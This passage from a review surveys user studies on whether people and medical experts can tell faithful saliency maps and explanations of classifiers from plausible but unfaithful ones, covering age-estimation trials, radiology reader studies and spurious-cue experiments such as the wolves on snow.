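| What participants saw | Average error in years (95% interval) | Rating of the maps, out of 7 |
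|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 (9.4–10.5) | – |
| Prediction | 8.4 (7.8–9.0) | – |
| Prediction and genuine map | 8.0 (7.5–8.5) | 5.37 |
| Prediction and spurious map | 8.5 (8.0–9.1) | 5.05 |
| Prediction and random map | 8.7 (8.1–9.2) | 4.71 |

Seeing the prediction clearly helped. Adding a map of any kind made no statistically significant difference, although the errors rose in the expected order. People who saw genuine maps without the prediction were off by 9.7 years on average, hardly better than people guessing unaided. Another group saw no maps, but the researchers introduced the network to them as a fallible teammate called Pat, with a picture of a robot. Their average error was 8.0 years, the same as for people who saw the prediction with genuine maps.

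Chu and colleagues also wanted to know whether bad maps would put people off the model. If $g$ is a participant's guess, $a$ the true age and $p$ the prediction, they measured

$$\text{error}=|g-a|,\qquad \text{distance from the prediction}=|g-p|$$

and took a small distance from the prediction as a sign of trust. After adjusting for differences between photographs and between participants, guesses were 0.4 years closer to the prediction with genuine maps than with no map, and 0.5 years further away with either spurious or random maps. None of these differences was significant, even for photographs on which the prediction was poor. The researchers had expected bad maps to do more damage if participants did not know the network's overall accuracy, but withholding that information made no significant difference.

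The most surprising result is the rating of 4.71 for random blobs, which is above the middle of the scale and only 0.66 points below the genuine maps. Some participants did notice the problem. One who saw random maps gave the prediction little weight because the model seemed to be "picking inaccurate locations". Another thought the model recognised faces badly but added that "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it". A participant with spurious maps described them as "totally out of whack, like on the wall". Only a few said they relied on the map to decide whether to use the prediction. One of them considered the prediction only when the marks were near the neck, eyes or mouth.

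### What the trial can show

Distance from the prediction is a rough measure of trust. Suppose the network predicts 40 and two participants both guess 42. They get the same trust score, even if one would have guessed 55 without seeing the prediction and the other would have guessed 42 anyway. Random assignment should spread such coincidences evenly across the groups, but they still add noise that can hide a small effect.

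A more serious problem is that participants had good reason to follow the prediction whatever the map looked like. The prediction lowered the average error by more than a year and a half, and most participants had already read how accurate the network was. Someone who noticed that the map was nonsense and rejected the prediction would probably have guessed worse. The null result for trust therefore does not show whether people missed the fault or saw it and sensibly followed the prediction anyway.

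The trial could also have missed a modest effect. The researchers calculated that about 83 participants per group, making ten guesses each, would give a 93% chance of detecting a difference of one year. The gap in error between genuine and random maps was smaller, at 0.7 years.

The ratings avoid the problem with trust but have other weaknesses. Chu and colleagues used a single question to ask how easy the explanations were to understand and whether they seemed reasonable. A blob on a wall is easy to understand, so a participant could give it a fairly high score without believing it. Each participant also saw only one kind of map, so those given random maps had no genuine one for comparison. Participants' only training was a short guide to reading the maps. Chu and colleagues accept that extensive training might change the results, but note that in earlier work on a different task, training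 people to read such explanations did not improve their performance when they could also see the prediction.

### When bad explanations do lower trust

People had already reacted badly to random explanations in an experiment with text. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, asked participants to decide whether tweets were offensive, first alone and then with a classifier's answers shown. The three classifiers had accuracies of 97%, 76% and 3%, the last because it was trained on reversed labels. Some participants saw no explanation, while others saw four highlighted words in each tweet, either those most important to the classifier or random ones.

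The researchers checked the highlights by giving each classifier only the four highlighted words. With the genuine highlights, the classifier gave the same answer as it did for the whole tweet at least 97% of the time. With random words, it did so 72% to 77% of the time, where coin-tossing would give about 50%. Few studies of this kind verify that the "good" explanations are faithful before showing them to people.

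Of 327 participants, 286 gave valid answers. For the classifier with 76% accuracy, the average score on a trust questionnaire was 2.6 with genuine highlights and 2.2 with random ones, a significant difference. People also felt they understood this classifier less with random highlights, rating their understanding 2.9 out of 5 instead of 3.8. For the best classifier, trust was 2.7 with either kind of highlight and 3.0 with none. For the worst, trust was near 2 in every condition. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people may pay closer attention to a system that makes a noticeable number of mistakes, which would explain why the quality of the highlights mattered only for the middle classifier.

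Participants' behavior was harder to interpret. With the best classifier, people who saw genuine highlights followed it into a mistake in 36% of possible cases, compared with 17% for random highlights and 6% for none. If that result is reliable, people did respond to the quality of the explanation, but in a harmful way, because the faithful highlights made wrong answers more persuasive. The result may not be reliable, though, because each participant had only about one chance to follow the best classifier into a mistake, and the researchers call this measure ambiguous.

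Random words are implausible as well as unfaithful, so the loss of trust might have nothing to do with faithfulness. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, varied plausibility alone. They showed 60 students 40 photographs of cats and dogs, with answers from a simulated classifier that was right either 95% or 70% of the time. Some students saw red boxes, which the researchers had drawn by hand, around eyes, ears and snouts. Others saw boxes around background and nondescript patches of fur, and the rest saw no boxes. All the students then predicted whether the classifier would get each of 50 new photographs right.

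The students who saw meaningless boxes expected significantly more mistakes than the other two groups, although the classifier's record did not depend on the boxes. Students who saw meaningful boxes did not expect better performance than those who saw no boxes. There was no real classifier, so neither kind of box could be faithful or unfaithful. Nourani and colleagues note that a real model might rely on the regions in the meaningless boxes, in which case the students would have rated it lower because of a faithful map.

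That reaction would be somewhat reasonable, because a classifier that depends on lawns may fail on a dog indoors. But the students were predicting how well it would classify more photographs of the same sort, and its record on the 40 they had just watched it classify was better evidence of that than the boxes were.

The displays may partly explain why implausible boxes mattered to these students while implausible maps made so little difference to Chu and colleagues' participants. Nourani and colleagues tested their boxes on 14 people beforehand and revised or dropped any that did not look clearly good or clearly bad. Their students also had to rate how well the boxes explained the answer for every photograph, which made the boxes hard to ignore. The participants in the age trial rated the maps once, at the end.

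An explanation can also sound sensible without any basis in the model. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, call this a bogus explanation. They asked 80 people whether each of ten old Eurovision songs had finished first or last, then showed them the answers of a supposed AI and let them reconsider. The AI was simulated and set to be right half the time. For 40 participants, each answer came with a paragraph that ChatGPT wrote based on a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

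Seven people with explanations changed at least one answer to match the AI, compared with ten without them. The group with explanations nevertheless reported slightly more trust, with a median of −0.22 against −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2, though only 31 people completed that questionnaire. The study found no significant differences between the groups.

The bogus explanations did not sway people, but this doesn't mean that people recognized them as bogus. Participants in both groups switched answers in only about 8% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them, so the explanations had little room to have an effect. Participants had also committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, which may have made them reluctant to change it. Of the 23 who commented on plausibility, only two called the explanations implausible. Nobody remarked that some of the explanations mentioned the singer's delivery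 or the tempo, although participants knew that the AI had only the artist's name, the country and the lyrics.

### Asking people directly

Trust and behaviour only indirectly show what people think of an explanation. *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (2020) asked participants directly to rate how truthful a heat map was, out of 10. When the photographs were blurred, maps based on the clear originals averaged 7.83, while uncorrected maps based on the blurred versions averaged between 3.05 and 4.98. Participants had also picked out the parts of each picture they considered important, and the uncorrected maps matched their choices much less well.

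People can evidently see when a map has shifted away from the object. But their ratings seem to reflect plausibility more than faithfulness, because blurring may also have changed which parts of the picture the network used.

*Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning* (Aziz, 2026), a thesis at LUT University in Finland, has the same difficulty with its standard of truth. Eight people rated explanations of 100 decisions about hate speech for plausibility, faithfulness and trustworthiness. Each decision appeared in four versions, one with only the classifier's label and three with text written by a GPT model, for 9,600 ratings in total. Their faithfulness ratings had a correlation of less than 0.03 with the thesis's measure of true faithfulness. Trust hardly depended on whether the classification was right, since ratings for wrong classifications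 were 96–98% as high as for correct ones.

The near-zero correlation is not strong evidence that people cannot recognise faithfulness. The ground truth was the set of words that human annotators had marked as reasons for a label, but the classifier may have used other words. The ratings, though numerous, also came from only eight people. The finding about wrong classifications is more useful because it doesn't depend on the annotators' choice of words.

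*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) tested judgments about causes more directly. Its 80 participants read AI models' step-by-step reasoning and tried to identify which steps depended on which. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and none reached 50%. When a large majority chose the same answer, it was right only 40% of the time. The task used text, and following a chain of reasoning is harder than looking at a bright patch. Still, the result is a reason not to treat agreement among viewers as evidence that an explanation is faithful.

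*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the cleanest test with heat maps, in which plausibility was removed from the experiment. Its 200 participants looked at wavy curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. One short stretch of each curve determined the class: a peak meant class A and a valley meant class B. The rest of the curve had peaks and valleys of similar size that did not affect the class. A heat map marked the important stretch either exactly or shifted sideways, so that it overlapped by 85%, 70% or 55%. The maps were otherwise alike in colour and smoothness, and participants had no prior idea of where the bright area should be.

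Participants saw 20 practice curves with the AI's answers, then predicted its answers for 20 more. Those shown exact maps were right 69% of the time, and those shown maps with 85% overlap were right 62.5% of the time, but this difference is too uncertain to interpret. With 70% and 55% overlap, accuracy fell to 54.4% and 52.5%, close to guessing. Even so, 40% and 37% of participants in these two groups agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those shown exact maps.

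Some participants may therefore have sensed that the worse maps were not helping, but many did not. Baer and colleagues also compared each person's ratings of the explanations with that person's accuracy. The correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.43 with exact maps and were mostly near zero with faulty ones. People who felt that a faulty map had helped them understand the AI were generally no better at predicting its answers than people who did not. Participants could have discovered the fault in the practice round, because the highlighted shape often did not match the class. But even with exact maps many participants never learned the rule, so some of those with faulty maps may have blamed themselves.

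### Not looking, not telling or not acting

A null result like that of Chu and colleagues can arise in three ways, each of which calls for a different remedy. People may not look at the map, they may look but fail to see that it is faulty, or they may recognise the fault and not act on it.

Some evidence suggests that people pay little attention to explanations. In the age trial, participants with genuine maps spent 5.9 seconds on each photograph, only 0.7 seconds more than those who saw just the prediction. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found more evidence by accident in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, a study of how people use an AI's advice to predict which university students will drop out. They had hidden an instruction in one of the explanations to check that participants were paying attention, and 87% of those who were shown it failed the check. Across the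 experiment, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases, and they took about half as long when the AI agreed with their first answer as when it disagreed.

The hidden instruction was a harsh test because it told people to choose a plainly wrong answer in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everybody, so some may have read it and refused. The explanations were also texts and bar charts, which take longer to absorb than a heat map. But the effect of agreement is believable, and *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) similarly reports that people who agreed with a model's verdict found fewer of the errors in its written reasoning. If the same holds for maps, viewers will look least carefully at a faulty map when the answer seems right.

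Looking harder at a plausible but unfaithful map would not help, because comparing it with the object, as Zhao and colleagues' participants did, does not reveal what the model used. People can see that an implausible map is odd, but they may explain it away. In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025), participants saw words highlighted as signs of a fake review. When they could not make sense of a word, they either ignored it or made up a reason that had nothing to do with the model. A blob beside someone's face may prompt similar guesses, such as that the model is judging age from the lighting.

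Swapping explanations between cases is a good way to test whether people can spot faulty ones, because the swapped explanations look normal. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) swapped written explanations of a model's predictions. Participants who judged the size of the model's error were right 47.9% of the time with the real explanation, 45.8% with one written for a different case and 45.0% with none. Both kinds slightly raised their confidence, although the increase for the swapped ones fell just short of statistical significance. People may not have noticed the swap, but we can't tell from the accuracy figures, because the real explanations didn't improve accuracy either.

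The comments in the age trial show that at least some people recognised the fault but followed the prediction anyway, and they had little reason not to. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes calculating, before a study begins, how much an ideal decision-maker could gain from an explanation. Its reanalysis of an earlier study on judging the sentiment of reviews found that most of the explanations could add almost nothing to the information people already had, so the study's disappointing results were predictable.

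The same reasoning applies to the random maps, which contained no information about the person's age or the network's mistakes. An ideal participant would have ignored them and done as well as with the prediction alone. The actual errors, 8.7 and 8.4 years, were not significantly different. But people could have had the same error whether the random maps fooled them completely or they immediately recognized the maps as uninformative.

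To separate the three possibilities, researchers would have to measure where people look, how they judge the maps and how they act, all in the same participants. They could track participants' eyes, show them two equally plausible maps of the same photograph and pay them for picking the one that matches the model. Participants could then revise their answer in a task where a faulty map is a reason to doubt the prediction. A planted cue would establish which map was right. Participants would also need to watch the model classify other photographs first, because otherwise they could only guess.

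## Are medical experts better judges of saliency maps?

Doctors are good judges of whether a saliency map is plausible. A radiologist, for example, knows what a collapsed lung looks like and can see at once whether a heat map marks it. It is less clear whether doctors are good judges of faithfulness, because they can't tell from anatomy what a classifier used. A doctor with firm expectations may also find a plausible map harder to doubt.

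### Trust follows what people know

Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, compared 22 computer science students with 22 doctors on three tasks: telling male from female monarch butterflies, monarchs from a similar species called the viceroy, and pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. They taught only the students how to tell the sexes apart, so the students were the experts on that task. They taught both groups to recognise viceroys. They gave no teaching on X-rays, which the doctors already knew how to read.

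For each task, participants saw four images with heat maps and decided whether to recommend or reject the model behind each one. The researchers told them that every image came from a different model with 97% accuracy, but had in fact invented the models and drawn the maps by hand. Each map clearly marked either the relevant part of the image or an irrelevant one. An "F-score" for faithfulness appeared beside each map and was either very high (such as 0.95) or very low (such as 0.05). The F-score is the share of slightly altered copies of the image on which the explanation, used as a simple stand-in for the classifier, produces the same or nearly the same output as the classifier.

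The trust scale ran from −2 for "reject" to 2 for "recommend". The table shows how much average trust rose when one of the explanation's two features changed and the other stayed the same.

| Change in the explanation | Butterfly sexes: doctors (lay) | Butterfly sexes: students (expert) | X-rays: students (lay) | X-rays: doctors (expert) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant area marked, F-score high | −0.10 | 1.50* | 0.23 | 1.81* |
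| Relevant area marked, F-score low | 0.25 | 1.05* | 0.00 | 1.11* |
| F-score raised, relevant area marked | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| F-score raised, irrelevant area marked | 0.80* | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

Asterisks mark results that remained significant after a correction for 36 tests. (The paper prints the corrected threshold as 0.0001, but 0.05 divided by 36 is about 0.0014, and the asterisks fit that figure.)

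The experts trusted a model more when its map agreed with what they knew. Both groups did the same on the viceroy task, where both were experts. The students behaved like experts only on the butterflies they had learned about, so the cause seems to be knowledge of the subject rather than something specific to doctors.

Han and colleagues also concluded that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness, but the evidence is much weaker. Only one of the four F-score results for laypeople was significant, and neither of the two for X-rays was. When the map marked the relevant area of an X-ray, the doctors even responded more to the F-score than the students did, although that result was not significant either.

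Participants could use the F-score to check whether a map was faithful, so the experiment also can't show whether they could have judged this from the map alone. It tests only whether they heed information about faithfulness. One student relied on the F-score for the X-rays because "I didn't know whether what it highlighted was correct". A doctor called the heat map "more important than any F value stats".

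That doctor was partly right. The area a map marks is a good reason to accept or reject the model only if the map is faithful. When the F-score was low, the doctors' preference for maps of the relevant area should therefore have shrunk to about zero, but it fell only from 1.81 to 1.11. Han and colleagues consider the laypeople's focus on faithfulness correct, which is also debatable. A high F-score means the map describes the model well, but someone who cannot tell whether the marked area is relevant still has little reason to recommend the model.

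### What a radiologist's outline measures

Medical researchers often test saliency maps by comparing them with outlines drawn by doctors, which builds the experts' preference into the test. Saporta, Gui and colleagues did this in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) for seven saliency methods and ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group outlined the same X-rays to show how closely experts agree.

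Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven, but its average overlap with the reference outlines was 26.6% lower than that of the second group of radiologists, and it did 29.4% worse on the pointing game. The gap in overlap was largest for lung lesions, at 76.2%. Grad-CAM did worst on small or irregularly shaped findings, perhaps because its grid had only 14 by 14 cells. On an X-ray 2,000 pixels wide, each cell is about 143 pixels wide, which is too coarse for a thin tube or a small lesion.

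The outlines are not a perfect standard either. The radiologists' average overlap with the reference never exceeded 0.720, and for two findings Grad-CAM overlapped with it more than they did. An outline also shows the full extent of a finding, while a classifier may need only part of it. For example, a classifier could recognise an enlarged heart from its border alone, and a faithful map would then leave the middle dark.

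Even a perfect outline would show only where a doctor sees disease, so a map's agreement with it measures plausibility. Saporta and colleagues explain that this makes poor agreement hard to interpret. The classifier may have used the wrong part of the X-ray and the map may have shown this correctly, the classifier may have used the right part and the map may have shown the wrong one, or both may have failed. They worry most that a hospital will reject a good classifier because of a bad map.

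Good agreement is ambiguous too, since some methods tend to mark the same structures whatever the classifier used. How much it reveals depends on how often the map would have matched the outline anyway:

$$\frac{P(D\mid\text{match})}{P(N\mid\text{match})}=\frac{P(D)}{P(N)}\times\frac{P(\text{match}\mid D)}{P(\text{match}\mid N)}$$

$D$ means that the classifier relied on the diseased area, and $N$ means that it relied on something else, such as a hospital's tag on the film. Suppose the two are equally likely at first. If a method's maps match the outline of the diseased area 80% of the time under $D$ and 10% of the time under $N$, a match raises the odds of $D$ to 8 to 1. If they match 80% of the time in both cases, the odds stay at 1 to 1, however convincing the map looks.

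Agreement with an outline can therefore be evidence about the model once researchers know how the method behaves when the model relies on something else. They could test this with planted cues or, less directly, with the kind of numerical tests that the breast MRI study recommended before doctors interpret any maps. Another option is to build the map into the classifier. *MedicalPatchNet* (2026) presents a chest X-ray classifier that works patch by patch, so its map comes from the classification itself. Its creators compared these maps with the outlines from Saporta and colleagues' project. Researchers can learn more from a match there about where the classifier found its evidence, but they still can't tell what that evidence was, because a classifier that responds to a tube lying across a diseased lung could also match the outline.

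Agreement can also serve as a warning signal, even if it doesn't measure faithfulness. In *Benchmarking saliency methods*, overlap was somewhat higher when the classifier was more confident, with a rank correlation of 0.285 across all findings. *Hierarchical diagnosis of breast phyllodes tumors enabled by deep learning* (2025) describes an ultrasound classifier whose maps centred on the inside of the tumour when the classifier was right and captured the key features poorly when it was wrong. The researchers advised radiologists to be wary of a prediction if the map strayed beyond the tumour's edge. This advice is reasonable if the pattern holds for new patients. The maps would then be useful in the same way as the highlights in Jacovi and Goldberg's example, which showed which answers were right without explaining them.

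Researchers can favour plausible maps as well. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* (2024) tested maps of chest X-rays with a form of the insertion test. Grad-CAM scored 0.594, worse than revealing areas at random (0.683). The researchers had found Grad-CAM's maps more focused and explainable than those of the top-scoring method, so they advised caution about the test. Random areas beat most of the methods, which may justify that caution but could also mean that the focused maps were unfaithful.

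### More disease found, and more imagined

Researchers need a reader study, rather than an outline, to find out whether a map helps a doctor. In a reader study, doctors diagnose real images with and without help. *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (Sayres, Taly and colleagues, 2019) reports one of the best known. Ten ophthalmologists graded 1,796 photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the retina's blood vessels. They worked unaided, with a model's grades, or with the grades and an integrated gradients heat map.

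Most of the benefit came from the grades. According to Ophthalmology 360, a news site for eye doctors, readers caught 79% of the moderate or worse cases with no help, 88% with grades and 89% with grades and heat maps. The heat maps made readers more accurate for patients who had retinopathy but less accurate for those who did not, so they could lead doctors to see disease in healthy eyes.

Integrated gradients may encourage this mistake. If the software rescales every map to full brightness, the marks on a healthy retina look as vivid as those on a diseased one, even when their total attribution is small. A doctor may then mistake these marks for lesions.

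Taly, Joseph and colleagues (2019) reported results for nine ophthalmologists in an earlier abstract of the study, *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading*. On a five-grade scale, the doctors graded diseased eyes correctly 47.5% of the time unaided, 56.9% with the model's grades, and 61.5% with both the grades and heat maps. The margins of error were about 5.5 points, so the extra gain from the maps is uncertain. The maps seemed most useful for poor photographs, diseased eyes on which the model was unsure, and advanced cases with signs that doctors often miss, such as scars from earlier laser treatment.

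*Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a screening system that shows marks only when the classifier detects retinopathy, to avoid the extra reading time that maps require. The rule should also prevent some overdiagnosis, because an eye that the classifier correctly classifies as healthy gets no marks. However, it does not protect against false alarms, where the marks could make a wrong answer more persuasive.

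### When the model is wrong

Explanations should matter most when a model is wrong, because they could give doctors a reason to reject its answer. Jabbour, Sjoding and colleagues (2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants (University of Michigan, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*). The clinicians reviewed descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

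Each clinician judged two cases unaided, three with an ordinary model, and three with a systematically biased model. About half also saw heat maps. Unaided accuracy was 73.0%, and the table shows the change from that in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model worsened clinicians' performance much more than the ordinary one improved it. Heat maps recovered only about a fifth of the loss, or 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The 95% interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so heat maps could still give substantial protection. But clinicians who saw them still did far worse with the biased model than with no model at all.

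Unlike these clinicians, radiologists specialize in imaging, but they also followed wrong advice. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023), radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that were sometimes deliberately wrong. They had a 78% chance of reaching the right diagnosis when the suggestion was correct, and a 72% chance of reaching a wrong diagnosis when it was incorrect.

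The radiologists used the heat maps, often before looking at the AI's suggestion, and especially when the explanations resembled their own reasoning about a case. But the maps did not make them rely less on wrong suggestions. Because the researchers designed the explanations by hand, the study shows how radiologists respond to heat maps but not whether they can tell faithful ones from unfaithful ones.

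Doctors may also check an explanation only when they disagree with the answer. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a study of HIV care that did not involve images, one clinician said they would probably not open the explanation if the AI's assessment of a patient's risk matched their own. Doctors who work this way save time, but they will not notice a model's bad reasoning behind an answer they agree with.

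### Do more experienced readers do better?

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 student radiographers with 40 qualified ones, using data from 2021. Participants looked for abnormalities on X-rays of arms and hands, first unaided, then with a Grad-CAM heat map, and finally with the AI's answer. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

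On examinations that contained an abnormality, accuracy fell from about 66% to 58% after participants saw the heat maps, then rose to 72% after they saw the AI's answer. Students said a heat map had changed their minds 23.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% for qualified radiographers. On the abnormal examinations, the students' accuracy fell from 63.3% to 50.7%, and the qualified radiographers' accuracy fell from 68.4% to 64.5%.

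Experience seems to have made people harder to sway, but that does not mean they were better at spotting faulty maps. Participants also saw the map before the answer, so they could not know whether it was meant to explain "abnormal" or "normal". Viewing conditions were poor too, as more than 40% of participants used a phone. The difference in accuracy between the two groups was not statistically significant.

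The retinopathy study supports the same conclusion. Chief Healthcare Executive's *Google Finds that AI Can Improve Ophthalmologist's Accuracy* reports that general ophthalmologists were 46.3% accurate unaided, retina specialists 62.3% and the model 57.9%. With assistance, the general ophthalmologists only matched the model, while the specialists began to surpass it. The specialists may have been better at deciding when to overrule the model, but they were also more accurate than it without assistance. These figures also do not separate the effect of the heat maps from that of the grades.

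Reviews have not found a consistent advantage for experts. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and found little evidence on how viewers' characteristics, including expertise, change the maps' effect. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (2025) found that clinicians' attitudes to AI and the correctness of its advice had more consistent effects than expertise or explanations.

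### Reader studies up to 2026

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Heat maps and similar methods appeared in 37 of them. About two thirds of the studies had ten or fewer clinicians, and the reviewers rated most studies at high risk of bias. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly. Only six studies directly tested safety, for example by including wrong predictions. Two found a benefit, and both used formats designed to make clinicians weigh alternatives, such as showing similar cases or arguments for and against a diagnosis.

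The better studies in the review give little support to heat maps. In a 2024 study, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes that the explanations prompted were wrong. In a 2025 breast cancer study, 28 clinicians became less accurate as the AI's advice grew more detailed, from a plain answer to maps of the tumour's location with confidence scores.

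Experts often criticize saliency maps harshly. In another of the reviewed studies, ten radiologists gave low ratings to maps of prostate MRI scans, mainly because the maps marked the wrong places. The radiologists may well have been right about the places, but as Saporta and colleagues argue, the classifier could be at fault rather than the maps.

Knowing anatomy doesn't always help people interpret a map either. In *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool* (2022), radiologists examined maps of lung scans and agreed on what only 5 of the 41 highlighted areas showed. They could all see which areas were highlighted, but couldn't tell what the classifier might have responded to there.

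A recent study of lung cancer scans was much more favourable to heat maps. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) reports that three radiologists read 912 images, first without Grad-CAM and then with it. Accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, reducing mistakes from about 30 to about one, and reading took roughly a quarter less time. Because the radiologists always saw the maps on the second reading, some of the gain could have come from having seen the images before. The study also did not compare the maps with showing the classifier's answer alone, which produced most of the improvement in the retinopathy and brain tumour studies.

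## Can people see from a map that a model relies on the wrong thing?

A classifier can do well in testing because of a spurious cue, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with it. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the test photographs often contain the same cue as the training photographs, so accuracy drops only on photographs without the cue. A saliency map that marks the cue could warn people earlier, if they draw the right conclusion from it.

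### Snow behind the wolves

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues raised hopes that people could see from a map that a model relies on the wrong thing, using a classifier they had deliberately made bad. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom of the picture and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

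Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. Eight answers were right, and the two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf with no snow in the picture. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered the same questions again after seeing LIME maps for the same photographs. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

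No control group answered twice without maps, so some of the change could come from taking a second look, or from the hint in being asked again. The case was also an easy one. Snow is simple to name, and LIME's cut-out patches make it hard to miss. (*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a larger husky and wolf task, with 242 participants and comparison conditions.)

Twelve of the students, or 44%, had thought of the snow before they saw a map. People can therefore learn a lot from a model's answers alone, and a fair test of maps needs a comparison group that sees only images and predictions. *Two4Two* (2021) describes such a baseline, in which 30 participants studied a grid of artificial images with a model's predictions and tried to work out the model's biases. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test with 240 people in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*.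 Participants who saw examples with predictions did better than those who saw explanations based on concepts, and about as well as those who saw images altered to change the model's answer. The study did not test saliency maps, but maps should have to beat the same baseline.

### Captions on cabs and cucumbers

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, used a cue that participants could hardly miss: captions written on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained several networks on these photographs. The caption always named the object for one network and was always a random word for another. They then tested each network on photographs without captions. If it still classified them well, they concluded that it relied mainly on the picture.

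Fifty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then looked at maps from one of these two networks, drawn with integrated gradients or SmoothGrad. Each worker saw four photographs with their maps, then rated how important the picture was to the model, how important the caption was, and how confident they felt. Workers correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were very confident in roughly the same share of wrong answers as right ones.

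Much of the error seems to come from the maps. Whenever one method's maps led workers to the right answer, the other method's maps did not, so people formed opposite impressions of the same network depending on which method the researchers used.

However, Kim and colleagues describe their ground truth as approximate, and it could be wrong if a network uses the caption when there is one and the picture when there is not. Such a network would still do well on photographs without captions, but a map that marked the caption would be faithful. For the network whose captions were always correct, workers thought the caption mattered more for cabs. Kim and colleagues count this as a mistake, and it may have been one, but their test cannot rule out that the network used the captions when they were present.

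They ran the experiment to support their own method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which gives a number for a whole class instead of a map for each photograph. To test whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, the user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and records the activity of one of the network's layers for each picture. A simple linear classifier learns to separate the two sets. The direction at right angles to its boundary, $v_C$, then stands for "more striped". If $f(x)$ is the layer's activity for a photograph $x$, and $h_k$ computes the score for class $k$ from that activity, then

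$$S_C(x)=\nabla h_k\big(f(x)\big)\cdot v_C$$

is how fast the score rises as the activity moves in the striped direction. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which $S_C(x)$ is positive. Random pictures also produce a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, and discard concepts whose scores are not consistent.

TCAV scores followed the approximate ground truth closely, but the 50 workers saw only saliency maps, so the experiment does not compare how well people read scores and maps. A TCAV score also does not measure the size of the effect. For the toy classifier that relies mostly on grass, the grass, the dog and the collar tag would all get the maximum TCAV score of 1, because more of each raises the "dog" score.

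### Would you sell this dog classifier?

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), 54 people played the role of quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They came from a university mailing list, and more than 80% had some experience of machine learning. They saw photographs of four dogs at a time, with a model's answers and maps, and rated whether the model was ready for sale on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

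One model was normal. The others had four different defects:

- Its last layer had random weights.
- It had learned from random labels.
- It was facing breeds that it had never seen.
- It had learned from photographs in which every breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees.

| Median rating | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
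| Normal model | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Model trained with planted backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Participants firmly rejected the models with the other three defects, but mainly because they could see that the breed names were wrong, and they rarely cited the maps. The planted backgrounds were harder to detect because the test photographs had them too and the model could name the breeds correctly. Most participants reported that the maps did not mark the part of the picture they expected, yet some still recommended the model.

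Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people fail to identify defective models from maps. That seems too harsh for the model with planted backgrounds, since its median rating fell by two points with both gradient and SmoothGrad maps. Integrated gradients didn't help, as the average rating was 3.05 for that model and 2.81 for the normal one. However, the study had no group without maps, so the odd backgrounds themselves could explain some of the lower ratings.

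### With and without a warning

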